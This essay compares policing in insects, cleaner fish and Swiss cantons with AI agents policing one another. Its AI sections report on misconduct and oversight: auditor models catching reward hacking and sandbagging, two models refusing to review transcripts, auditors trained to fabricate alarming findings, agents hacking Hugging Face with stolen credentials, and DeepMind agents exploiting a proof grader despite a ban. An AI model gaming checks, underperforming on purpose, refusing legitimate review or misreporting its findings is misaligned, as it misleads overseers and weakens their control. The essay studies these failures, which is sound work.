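*A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) checks the theory's predictions against data from the 26 Swiss cantons, which run their own police forces under one criminal code. It replaces relatedness with an index of similarity among residents. A canton scored higher if it had fewer people and a smaller proportion of foreigners.

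The theory predicts that where people are more similar, there will be less crime for a given level of policing and less need for police. Both patterns appeared in all three years examined. In 2009, similarity had a correlation of −0.81 with crime, holding police spending constant, and −0.54 with police spending. Geneva, where 39% of residents were foreigners, spent about 790 francs per resident on police and recorded 141 crimes per 1,000 residents. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a canton of fewer than 16,000 people where 10% were foreigners, spent about 240 francs per resident and recorded 27 crimes per 1,000.

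The theory also predicts that policing reduces crime, but cantons that spent more on police had more crime (correlation 0.70 in 2009). Kümmerli attributes this to cantons spending more in response to crime, so he compared changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 residents in the 16 cantons that increased their spending, and rose by 1.8 in the six that reduced it.

This is weak evidence that policing works as the theory describes. The difference between the two groups of cantons is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.038), although the correlation between the changes (−0.44) is significant in a two-sided test. The similarity index is a bigger problem because it gives low scores to populous cantons with many foreigners. Those cantons include large cities, which may have more crime for reasons unrelated to how alike their residents are. Kümmerli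 warns that correlations cannot establish causes.

Even if the pattern is real, it may have a cause other than an instinct about kin. Kümmerli suggests that people in small, homogeneous communities may behave better because they expect to meet again and care about their reputations. That explanation could apply to AI agents if they keep a lasting identity. The police in this study are paid government employees, so the study provides little evidence about whether citizens would police one another.

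### What takes the place of kinship

In the partnerships between species, the enforcer has a private reason to act. The soybean gets more nitrogen for its resources, and the client fish avoids another bite. In Frank's model, the enforcer instead gets a share in the group's output, an incentive that works best when the group is small or policing takes few resources. The human players had neither incentive and acted out of anger.

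Enforcers that are not kin also tend to have sanctions that are effective and take little effort. A soybean can cut off oxygen that its bacteria cannot get elsewhere, so it does not need to overpower them. The closest equivalent among AI systems is a platform that supplies agents with computing power or access to customers. It can withdraw these from an agent that cheats, and it has a commercial reason to do so if cheating drives customers away. But a platform is an authority, so this would not be mutual policing.

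Agents without such control can still refuse to deal with a cheat, as the client fish does. This works only if they have other partners and can recognise the cheat if it comes back. Refusal is also a weak sanction against an agent that controls something the others cannot do without. A client fish with only one cleaner in reach must choose between being bitten and keeping its parasites.

Each of these enforcers protects only itself and those whose interests it shares. A soybean penalises bacteria that do not benefit it, regardless of how they affect neighbouring plants. A platform or a group of agents would likewise have reason to stop cheating that harms it, but people outside the arrangement would benefit only if harm to them also harmed the enforcer.

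## Detecting violations

An AI agent that polices others often has to infer whether one of them broke a rule from reports, finished work and records of what they did. A honeybee worker inspecting an egg also relies on indirect evidence, since she has usually not seen who laid it and must judge from the egg itself, whereas a client fish feels the bite of a cheating cleaner fish. An enforcer that relies on indirect evidence will sometimes miss an offender and sometimes accuse the innocent, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

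### Marks on eggs

Florida carpenter ant workers tell the queen's eggs from workers' eggs by the waxy hydrocarbons on the surface. According to *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024), the queen of an established colony coats her eggs with a mixture that includes shorter molecules, which workers' eggs lack. Workers tend the eggs that carry these molecules and eat the ones that don't. Researchers have also saved worker-laid eggs by adding hydrocarbons like the queen's, which is good evidence that workers respond to the chemicals themselves rather than to some other difference between the eggs. Moore and Liebig found that the mark works very well in large colonies.

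The mark does not identify the individual that laid the egg. Eggs from a queen who has just founded a colony lack the shorter hydrocarbons, and workers in established colonies eat these eggs too. After the queen dies, workers stop destroying worker-laid eggs, which suggests they partly learn which eggs to accept.

Biologists know less about the honeybee's mark, although they have studied honeybee policing the longest. They have suspected esters, compounds that the queen produces in her Dufour's gland, near the sting. Hydrocarbons also differ between queen-laid and worker-laid honeybee eggs, but they seem to matter little for policing. *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* (2009) reports that an extensive search had not shown conclusively what the mark is or whether it is an honest signal, one that workers cannot fake.

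### How strict to be

Marks vary from egg to egg, and some of the queen's eggs may carry a weaker mark than some of the workers' eggs, so workers need a threshold, a strength of mark below which they eat the egg. If it is high enough to catch nearly all worker-laid eggs, they also destroy many of the queen's, and lowering it to spare those eggs lets more of the workers' eggs survive.

Suppose the strength of the mark follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of egg, and the average queen-laid egg scores three standard deviations above the average worker-laid egg. The table compares three thresholds for 1,000 male eggs, 70 laid by workers and 930 by the queen, the proportions found in honeybees. The last column uses the values from the earlier calculation. A policing worker gains 0.10 when a queen's son replaces another worker's son. She loses 0.25 when a queen-laid egg is destroyed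 and the queen fails to replace it. The queen fails to replace 15% of her destroyed eggs.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average worker-laid egg | Worker-laid eggs destroyed, of 70 | Queen-laid eggs destroyed, of 930 | Policing worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 62 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 68 | 148 | 1.3 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest catches nine or ten more worker-laid eggs but also destroys about 126 more queen-laid eggs. The lowest of the three thresholds is therefore best for the policing worker.

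This depends on how common the offence is. In the tree wasp colonies described earlier, workers laid 1.85 male eggs for each one the queen laid, or about 649 of every 1,000. If the marks, gains and losses stay the same, the policing worker's net gain is 54 at the lowest threshold and 61 at the highest, so being strict is better for her. The highest threshold is also more accurate, since the queen's eggs make up only 8% of the eggs she destroys, compared with 68% in the honeybee's proportions.

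Successful deterrence therefore makes detection harder. As fewer workers lay eggs, a larger share of the eggs destroyed at any given threshold will be the queen's. Real honeybees seem to tell eggs apart somewhat better than the hypothetical bees in the table, since they destroy about 98% of worker-laid eggs but only 9.6% of the queen's eggs in male cells.

### Anarchic honeybees

In rare honeybee lineages, workers lay eggs while the queen is alive, and their nestmates leave many of those eggs alone. Biologists call these bees anarchic and first described such a colony in Australia in 1994.

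Anarchic workers chemically resemble queens. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020) summarises the evidence that they produce more of the queen pheromone 9-HDA in their head glands, and that their eggs carry high levels of esters like those from the queen's Dufour's gland. This presumably helps both the workers and their eggs escape policing, but that inference assumes the esters are at least part of the mark that other workers look for.

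The same study explains why this kind of cheating should be harder in the common wasp. A single hormone appears to control both a wasp's fertility and the chemicals that mark a queen's eggs. A worker that gave her eggs a more queen-like coating would probably also carry queen-like chemicals on her own body, which would reveal to her nestmates that she was laying. This protection could fail if natural selection separated the two traits.

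Anarchy probably stays rare because it limits its own spread. An anarchic worker gains sons, but a colony with many laying workers has fewer workers to feed the young. Her sons also carry only half her genes, and they do no policing, egg-laying or other work that could spread the habit within the colony. This last limit does not apply to the Cape honeybee.

### The Cape honeybee

Cape honeybees live in the far south of South Africa. Their workers can produce daughters without mating, because two nuclei inside the unfertilised egg fuse, giving it the double set of chromosomes that a female needs. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (2016) reports that more than 99% of Cape bee workers' eggs develop this way, compared with less than 1% in other honeybees.

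Pirk and colleagues found that Cape workers police one another's eggs in their own colonies. Some Cape workers also invade colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, a lighter-coloured bee of central and southern Africa. Brazil imported *scutellata* in the 1950s, and its descendants there became known as "killer" bees, according to *Attack of the dark clones* (2021). South African *scutellata* colonies are also defensive, but this has not protected them from Cape workers.

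An invading worker often develops into a pseudoqueen with active ovaries. She smells like a queen, reproducing the secretions of several of the queen's glands, including the esters from the Dufour's gland, and her hosts treat her as one. Her eggs become more workers like herself. The colony loses its real queen, the invader's descendants take over, and the colony eventually dies.

*Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (2019) reports that invasions by parasitic Cape bees have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990, and that the parasites now cover about 275,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom. All of them carry the genetic signature of a single ancestral worker. Cape bees vary widely in how well they dominate reproduction, so the invasion favoured the worker that was best at it, and her daughters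 were almost exact copies of her.

That copying made the failure much larger than anarchy. An anarchic worker produces mostly sons, while a Cape worker's daughters inherit all the traits that let her pass as a queen and can go on to invade other colonies. The hosts have some resistance, and they respond more strongly when further parasites follow the first. But their policing evolved to catch nestmates, and it has coped badly with an outsider that their ancestors rarely met.

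If a monitor fails to recognise a violation by one copy of an AI model, it will probably miss the same violation by the other copies, however many there are.

### A liar among four scouts

AI agents often depend on what other agents tell them, so they need to notice when a source is lying. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a test of whether the company's Claude models notice such lies.

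In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 scored decisions about something it could not observe, such as which of two routes was better. It relied on four scouts that followed the researchers' scripts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, for example the speed of traffic on one road, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

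Overlapping reports from scouts make it possible to find a liar. When two scouts disagree about a road, one of them must be wrong, but the listener cannot tell which. If a third scout reports on that road and agrees with one of the two, the listener has reason to suspect the other.

Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averaged all the reports, even when they contradicted one another. "Learn who lies" ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between these policies in every scenario. In the routing task, all the models became less accurate as the scout lied more often, but Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

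Capable models can therefore detect some lies without a warning, though the conditions were favourable. Three of the four scouts were honest, their reports overlapped, and the liar never changed its behaviour in response to suspicion. The listener also had more reason to look for the liar than an agent protecting a third party has, because bad reports lowered its own score.

### Evidence that only one agent holds

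A violation may have only one witness. The other agents must then believe a report they cannot check, even if everything else they know suggests it is false.

Anthropic tested something close to this, without any lying, by having groups of four agents choose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

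Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded in 17% to 36% of episodes, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the decisions themselves were not hard. Human groups fail in the same way. People discuss what everybody already knows, and those with other information either don't mention it or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

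Making agents more sceptical would not solve both problems. The source that disagreed with the rest was the liar in the scout experiment but was often right in the voting experiment. Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this by attaching conditions to trust. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain, but protect a lone witness. Agents do not yet have many comparable safeguards.

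### AI systems that audit other AI systems

An agent usually leaves a transcript, a record of its actions and often its written reasoning. Transcripts can be far too long for people to read, so developers increasingly use another AI model to check them.

To measure how well auditors detect misconduct, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assembled 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and reported results on the 2,690 that people had reviewed. It concentrated on reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. With the threshold set so that auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

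The share of correct accusations again depends on how common the offence is. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve reward hacking, such an auditor catches 87 of them and also flags 495 runs without it, so 15% of its accusations are right. If 10 runs involve it, fewer than 2% are right. METR can tolerate this because its staff review flagged runs before acting on them, and bees can tolerate mistakes because the queen usually lays another egg. A population of agents that automatically sanctioned every flagged run would have neither protection.

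False alarms also weaken deterrence. A catch rate of 87% exceeds the five in six needed to deter free-riding in the four-player game. But if a player who contributes also has a 5% chance of receiving the two sanctions, free-riding raises the risk by only 82 percentage points. The expected extra loss is then 0.82 × 6, or 4.92 tokens, slightly less than the 5 tokens gained, so free-riding would be profitable.

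Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests in October 2026 with some of the original auditors and some newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also the best auditor in METR's own tests, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that auditors have improved. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and warns that its estimates are noisy.

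Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. For mutual policing, such a refusal is as useless as a review that misses every violation.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Estimating the rate does not require knowing which accusations are right. If an auditor with METR's error rates flags 582 runs in 10,000, the true rate works out to 1%. However, the estimate is sensitive to those error rates. If the auditor really flags 4.5% of innocent runs instead of 5%, the same 582 flags imply a true rate of 1.6%.

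The measured catch rates for sandbagging may be too high. METR found no natural examples of the more serious kinds, so it instructed a model to sandbag and then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. The resulting examples are often obvious, and METR expects real sandbagging to be subtler. Auditors also missed some blatant cases of reward hacking. An auditor gave a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 to an agent that had tampered with the clock that timed its program.

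AI auditors faced much heavier demands in a real investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

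METR calls these agents "often unreliable" but gives no overall error rate. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

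The auditors also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One auditor described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project, but did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second auditor to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that either auditor was lying, but is not confident that it would have caught a lie. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model as the auditors. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge others from the same company fairly.

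Using more auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 13% of violations independently, together they would miss fewer than 2%, but if they overlook the same cases, they still miss 13%. Copies of a model can make very similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their version of the code the same name.

Developers can train better auditors, but a poorly designed reward makes them worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model under examination. The auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the better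 one. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, since otherwise the auditor reported problems in too many models that had none. Schemes like Brin's, which would reward AIs for exposing one another, need a similar safeguard against false reports.

### Marks, acts, reasoning and principles

Workers and AI auditors have different things to go on, and each kind of evidence fails in its own way.

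| What the enforcer observes | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The mark on an egg | Whether a queen or a worker probably laid it | Some workers produce queen-like chemicals |
| An agent's acts | Violations that leave a trace in its work | Deliberate failure can look like honest failure |
| An agent's written reasoning | Intentions that never show in its acts | The text may not reflect what drives the agent |
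| An agent's stated principles | Which rules it is supposed to follow | It may not follow them |

Bees have the simplest task because they inspect the same egg they would remove, and do not need to know which worker laid it or why. Among AI agents, reward hacking is the most similar case, since the cheating is usually visible in the code. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from its auditors, the auditors caught reward hacking about as well as they did with it, although few examples allowed this comparison.

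Hiding the reasoning did, however, make the auditors noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. A wrong answer looks much the same whether the agent could not find the right one or chose not to give it. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks, since a single transcript may show no sign of sandbagging.

Auditors that depend on written reasoning are vulnerable to changes in how models reason. METR made the reasoning text shorter, vaguer or multilingual, and its auditors did about as well as before. That is reassuring about changes in style, but it is little evidence about a model whose text leaves out what matters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more worrying. AISI tests models before their release, and it reported that several of the properties that make them possible to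 monitor are weakening.

Stated principles are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest, because an agent can sincerely endorse a rule and still break it. Anthropic found a similar gap in every model it tested. The models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they were not disposed to act on this unprompted. Some proposals assume that agents can read one another's constitutions, but agents would also have to compare each constitution with what its holder does.

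## Whether AI agents sanction one another, and whether it works

Catching a violation achieves little unless someone then makes it unprofitable. Researchers have mostly used versions of the public goods game to test whether AI agents will do this. Every sanction in these games has an exact cost and effect, and the results have been mixed. A mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind is closer to the work companies give to agents. Cheating broke out during the experiment, although the researchers had not planned it. Many of the agents objected, but they had no means of stopping it.

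### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and one without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions then received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents could not talk, and the researchers changed their labels every round so that they could not identify repeat offenders. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

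If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. But when all seven are in one group, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent. It gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Five punishment tokens would take 15 from it and six would take 18, so free-riding leaves it worse off only if the other six spend at least six tokens punishing it, or one each.

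The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The figures for people come from the 2006 experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
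| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four ordinary models contributed about 15.4 tokens on average, and the five reasoning versions about 9.5. The agents' explanations suggest a reason for this gap, since models that became more cooperative over the game gave cooperative arguments for their choices far more often than o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed. In one round, o1-mini reasoned that nobody could make it contribute in the group without sanctions, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

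More reasoning did not always mean less cooperation, however. The three o3-mini versions differ only in how much they reason, and those that reasoned more contributed more. This is weak evidence because the high-reasoning version had only one run, as did o1-preview, while the other models had five.

Unlike people, every model gave out more rewards than punishments. This matters because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, and the group has to keep paying it. For rewards alone to make contributing worthwhile, a full contributor would have to receive about 16 tokens more than a free-rider in every round. By contrast, if everyone believes a threat of punishment, nobody has to spend tokens carrying it out.

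As in the human experiments, punishment can also cost a group more than it brings in. The o3-mini agents on the high setting had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and ended their rounds with about 37 tokens on average, compared with the 40 they would have had if they had neither contributed nor punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show that some models cooperate well where sanctions are available, but they do not show that the sanctions cause the cooperation. Agents chose their own groups, and no version of the game removed sanctions for everyone. Llama's agents gave nearly 94% of their tokens while hardly punishing anyone, so they may have been disposed to give regardless of sanctions.

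### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made the missing comparison by running the public goods game with and without punishment. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. After seeing what the others had contributed, an agent could spend a token to take three from any of them. Adding punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments Teo used for comparison, but lowered them slightly in all six sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5.

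| Model size, in billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

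In three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment. Revenge does not explain this, because agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. In two of these three sizes, agents already singled out high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" and "points", and none of the words consistently raised or lowered contributions.

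Badly targeted punishment cannot fully explain the fall in contributions, though. Contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, where punishment had almost no relation to how much an agent gave. But they also fell in the largest model, where agents punished low contributors, as people usually do. Keeping a token gained an agent 0.6 tokens. If the last column counts punishment tokens, keeping a token in the largest model also drew 0.25 punishment tokens, which took away 0.75 tokens. On that reading, agents would have done slightly better by contributing.

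These agents may not have responded to the incentive at all. Teo found that the models mostly settled on a level of contribution and stayed near it. Even when told that a round was the last, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount. Individual bees don't need to respond to policing, because natural selection adjusts their behaviour to it. Nothing similar adjusts a language model with fixed weights during a game, so a sanction can change its behaviour only if the model takes the sanction into account when deciding what to do.

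The comparison with people also makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is. Without punishment, human contributions in Teo's comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens over the game. Much of the benefit of punishment in people therefore comes from preventing a decline that these models did not show. The models could still have contributed much more, since the largest model gave only 8 of its 20 tokens in the last round.

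Teo treats the targeting result as tentative because it changed with model size and the wording of the prompt. The program that recorded the agents' answers also could not read some of them and counted those as zero punishment. The Qwen 2.5 models are old and fairly small, so stronger models may not fail in the same way.

### Agreeing on a rule first

In both of these games, the agents had to decide for themselves what deserved punishment. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents write their own rule. Their agents fished from a shared stock that regrew between rounds. If R is the stock left after fishing and K is the most the water can support, the stock regrows by

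rR(1 − R/K)

where r is the growth rate. With K at 100, a stock of 50 grows by 5 fish at the study's low rate of 0.2 and by 15 at its high rate of 0.6. Nobody told the agents how their actions would affect what they earned. In each round they decided how hard to fish and whether to punish anyone at their own expense. They then proposed a rule in plain words and voted on the proposals.

Gupta and colleagues tested what happens without punishment only on simple programs that followed fixed formulas. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish stock ran down faster, so punishment did matter in the simulated fishery. But a formula determined how often each program inspected and punished the others, so the test cannot show whether language models would choose to inspect and punish one another.

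With language models, the researchers instead removed the vote, the information about how well other agents were doing, or both. Societies with neither lasted about 16 rounds before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Those with only the information lasted just under 18, and those with only the vote lasted 27. The researchers do not report removing punishment in any of these versions. If it was available throughout, being able to punish did little to help agents that had not agreed on what to punish. But agents that agree on a rule also know how much to fish, so the vote might have helped even if nobody enforced the result.

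A rule's content may matter less than the practice it gives agents at enforcing rules. In 2020, Köster, Leibo and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to gather berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was a taboo that other agents punished. They did better still when the researchers added a taboo against a harmless berry, because it gave them more practice at enforcement. Those agents began with no knowledge of rules, whereas language models have already been trained on text about rules and punishments, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

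### Giving one agent the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a manager had the power to punish. This is enforcement by an authority rather than by peers, but it can still show whether agents respond to sanctions from another agent. Five agents, each told to maximise its own earnings, played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each. Only the manager saw what each agent had contributed. Each round, it could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards, and every token spent changed the recipient's earnings by three.

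In the study, agents running on Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Agents running on Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager, but did so in between 56% and 76% of cases with one. However, only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate test with no manager, messages alone raised Grok from 4.5% to 95% and brought Qwen to 62%. Messaging could therefore account for most of the improvement that the study credits to enforcement.

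Groups that mixed five different models give a cleaner comparison, because they could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate fell by half a percentage point in the only mixture that excluded Qwen and by 9 to 19.5 points in those that included it. When both Qwen and Grok were present, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. Yet four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept cooperation at 99.5% alongside a single Qwen agent, with no manager. Enforcement seems to have mattered most when the group contained more than one unwilling member.

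Publicizing punishments also made a small difference. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, the Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents kept all their promises about how much they would contribute. When punished agents saw only that they had lost tokens, these models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% either way.

The researchers ran each version of the game only five times and give no margins of error, though their results can vary widely. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed something in 96% of cases in one experiment without messages or a manager, and in 55.5% in another with apparently the same design. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a contribution of even one token as cooperation, so Claude scored 100% while giving only half its tokens.

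### Why the games disagree

The four studies mostly tested different things, and only two compared language models with and without a power to punish.

| Study | Who could punish | Could agents communicate? | Effect of adding the power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Any member of the group with sanctions | No | Not tested |
| Teo | Any player | No | Final contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens |
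| Gupta and colleagues | Any agent | Through proposals and votes | Tested only with formula-driven programs |
| Seyedin and colleagues | A manager | Yes | Cooperation rose by 9 to 19.5 points in mixed groups that included Qwen |

The two studies that made the comparison differ in who did the punishing. In Teo's study, the agents had to work out what punishment was for, and several sizes of the model punished the wrong players. The manager in the other study had a defined job, a budget for it and a duty to give reasons. Because only one agent had that role, agents could not leave the punishing to one another.

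The agents facing sanctions also differed. Seyedin and colleagues told theirs to maximise their earnings, which gave them a reason to avoid fines, and let them discuss their next actions. Teo's agents could not talk to one another and apparently could not adjust their behaviour. Sanctions can also add little when agents are already willing to cooperate. That would explain why a manager made almost no difference to the mixture without Qwen, and why Llama's agents contributed so much even though they rarely punished one another.

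Most of the models in these games are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, and stronger models may be better at both choosing whom to punish and responding to threats. The games also give players an explicit option to punish, whereas agents in ordinary work may discover cheating that nobody has prepared them for.

### Cheating in a swarm of mathematicians

In a study published in September 2026, Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved questions. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected each one. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which stored every accepted proof.

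The researchers told every agent not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be detected and given no credit. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and had not set out to test for cheating.

After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader, and within another 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the remaining 34. The exploit spread through the library, where agents that opened accepted proofs to learn good technique found fraudulent ones and copied them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, likens the episode to a flash crash.

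| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept looking for real proofs |

Most agents never learned of the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 24 objected and 14 cheated, but the cheats still won.

### How refusal gave way

The converts had two reasons to change their minds. They saw the grader accept false proofs without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing to cheats, because each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a solution, and an agent that spent time on a real proof could find the problem already taken.

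The pace of the run shows how strong this pressure was. The swarm had been solving a problem about every 92 seconds, but once the cheating began, it closed one about every 48 seconds. An honest proof might take ten minutes, and in that time the swarm would close about a dozen of the remaining 34 problems.

A simple calculation captures both reasons. Suppose solving a problem is worth 1, the chance that the organisers reject a false proof is p, and the chance that an honest attempt succeeds before anyone else takes the problem is q. Cheating then pays if

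1 − p > q

An agent does better to stay honest if it puts p, the chance that a false proof is rejected, at 0.9 and q, the chance of winning a race honestly, at 0.3. If it sees enough false proofs accepted to lower p to 0.2, and loses enough races to lower q to 0.05, cheating is worth 0.8 and honesty 0.05. Every unpunished violation lowers both estimates, so a few cheats can lead others to cheat without trying to persuade them.

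The threatened penalty was weak even for an agent that believed it. An agent caught submitting a false proof would lose only the credit for that proof. This cancels the gain, much as egg-eating does, but leaves the agent no worse off than if it had failed honestly. On a problem too hard for it, where q is close to zero, an agent could therefore gain by cheating unless detection was certain. Disqualification would have been a stronger penalty, because an agent with three genuine solutions would have risked losing all of them.

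Most agents that initially held back did not give in. If the 24 whistleblowers and the 5 converts all refused at first, about one in six changed sides in less than half an hour. The run ended when the problems ran out, so it is unknown how many more would have changed sides. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so a single unusual agent is unlikely to have been responsible.

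### Objections without power

Nobody had asked the agents to police one another. An agent called prover-beta examined the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three others that they had been swindled. It also filed reports demanding disqualifications and declared a boycott, writing in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw was real but declined to use it. It warned everyone on the public board, sent the organisers a bug report and then left the experiment. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

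Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical repairs. An agent that gains from a flaw may therefore still report it, although it may already have received its credit by then.

The agents sent their complaints to an address that they understood would reach the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. The agents also could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. They could detect violations but not suppress them, whereas a honeybee worker can eat another worker's egg on the spot.

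The boycott was the only sanction available to the honest agents, and in this setting it helped the cheats. Unlike cleaner fish, which need clients, the cheats needed nothing from prover-beta, and each honest agent that stopped work left them with one fewer competitor.

Warnings did little better. They may have kept some agents from joining in, but they could not reopen a problem that had closed. Prover-rho's public message also revealed the flaw to any agent that might be tempted by it.

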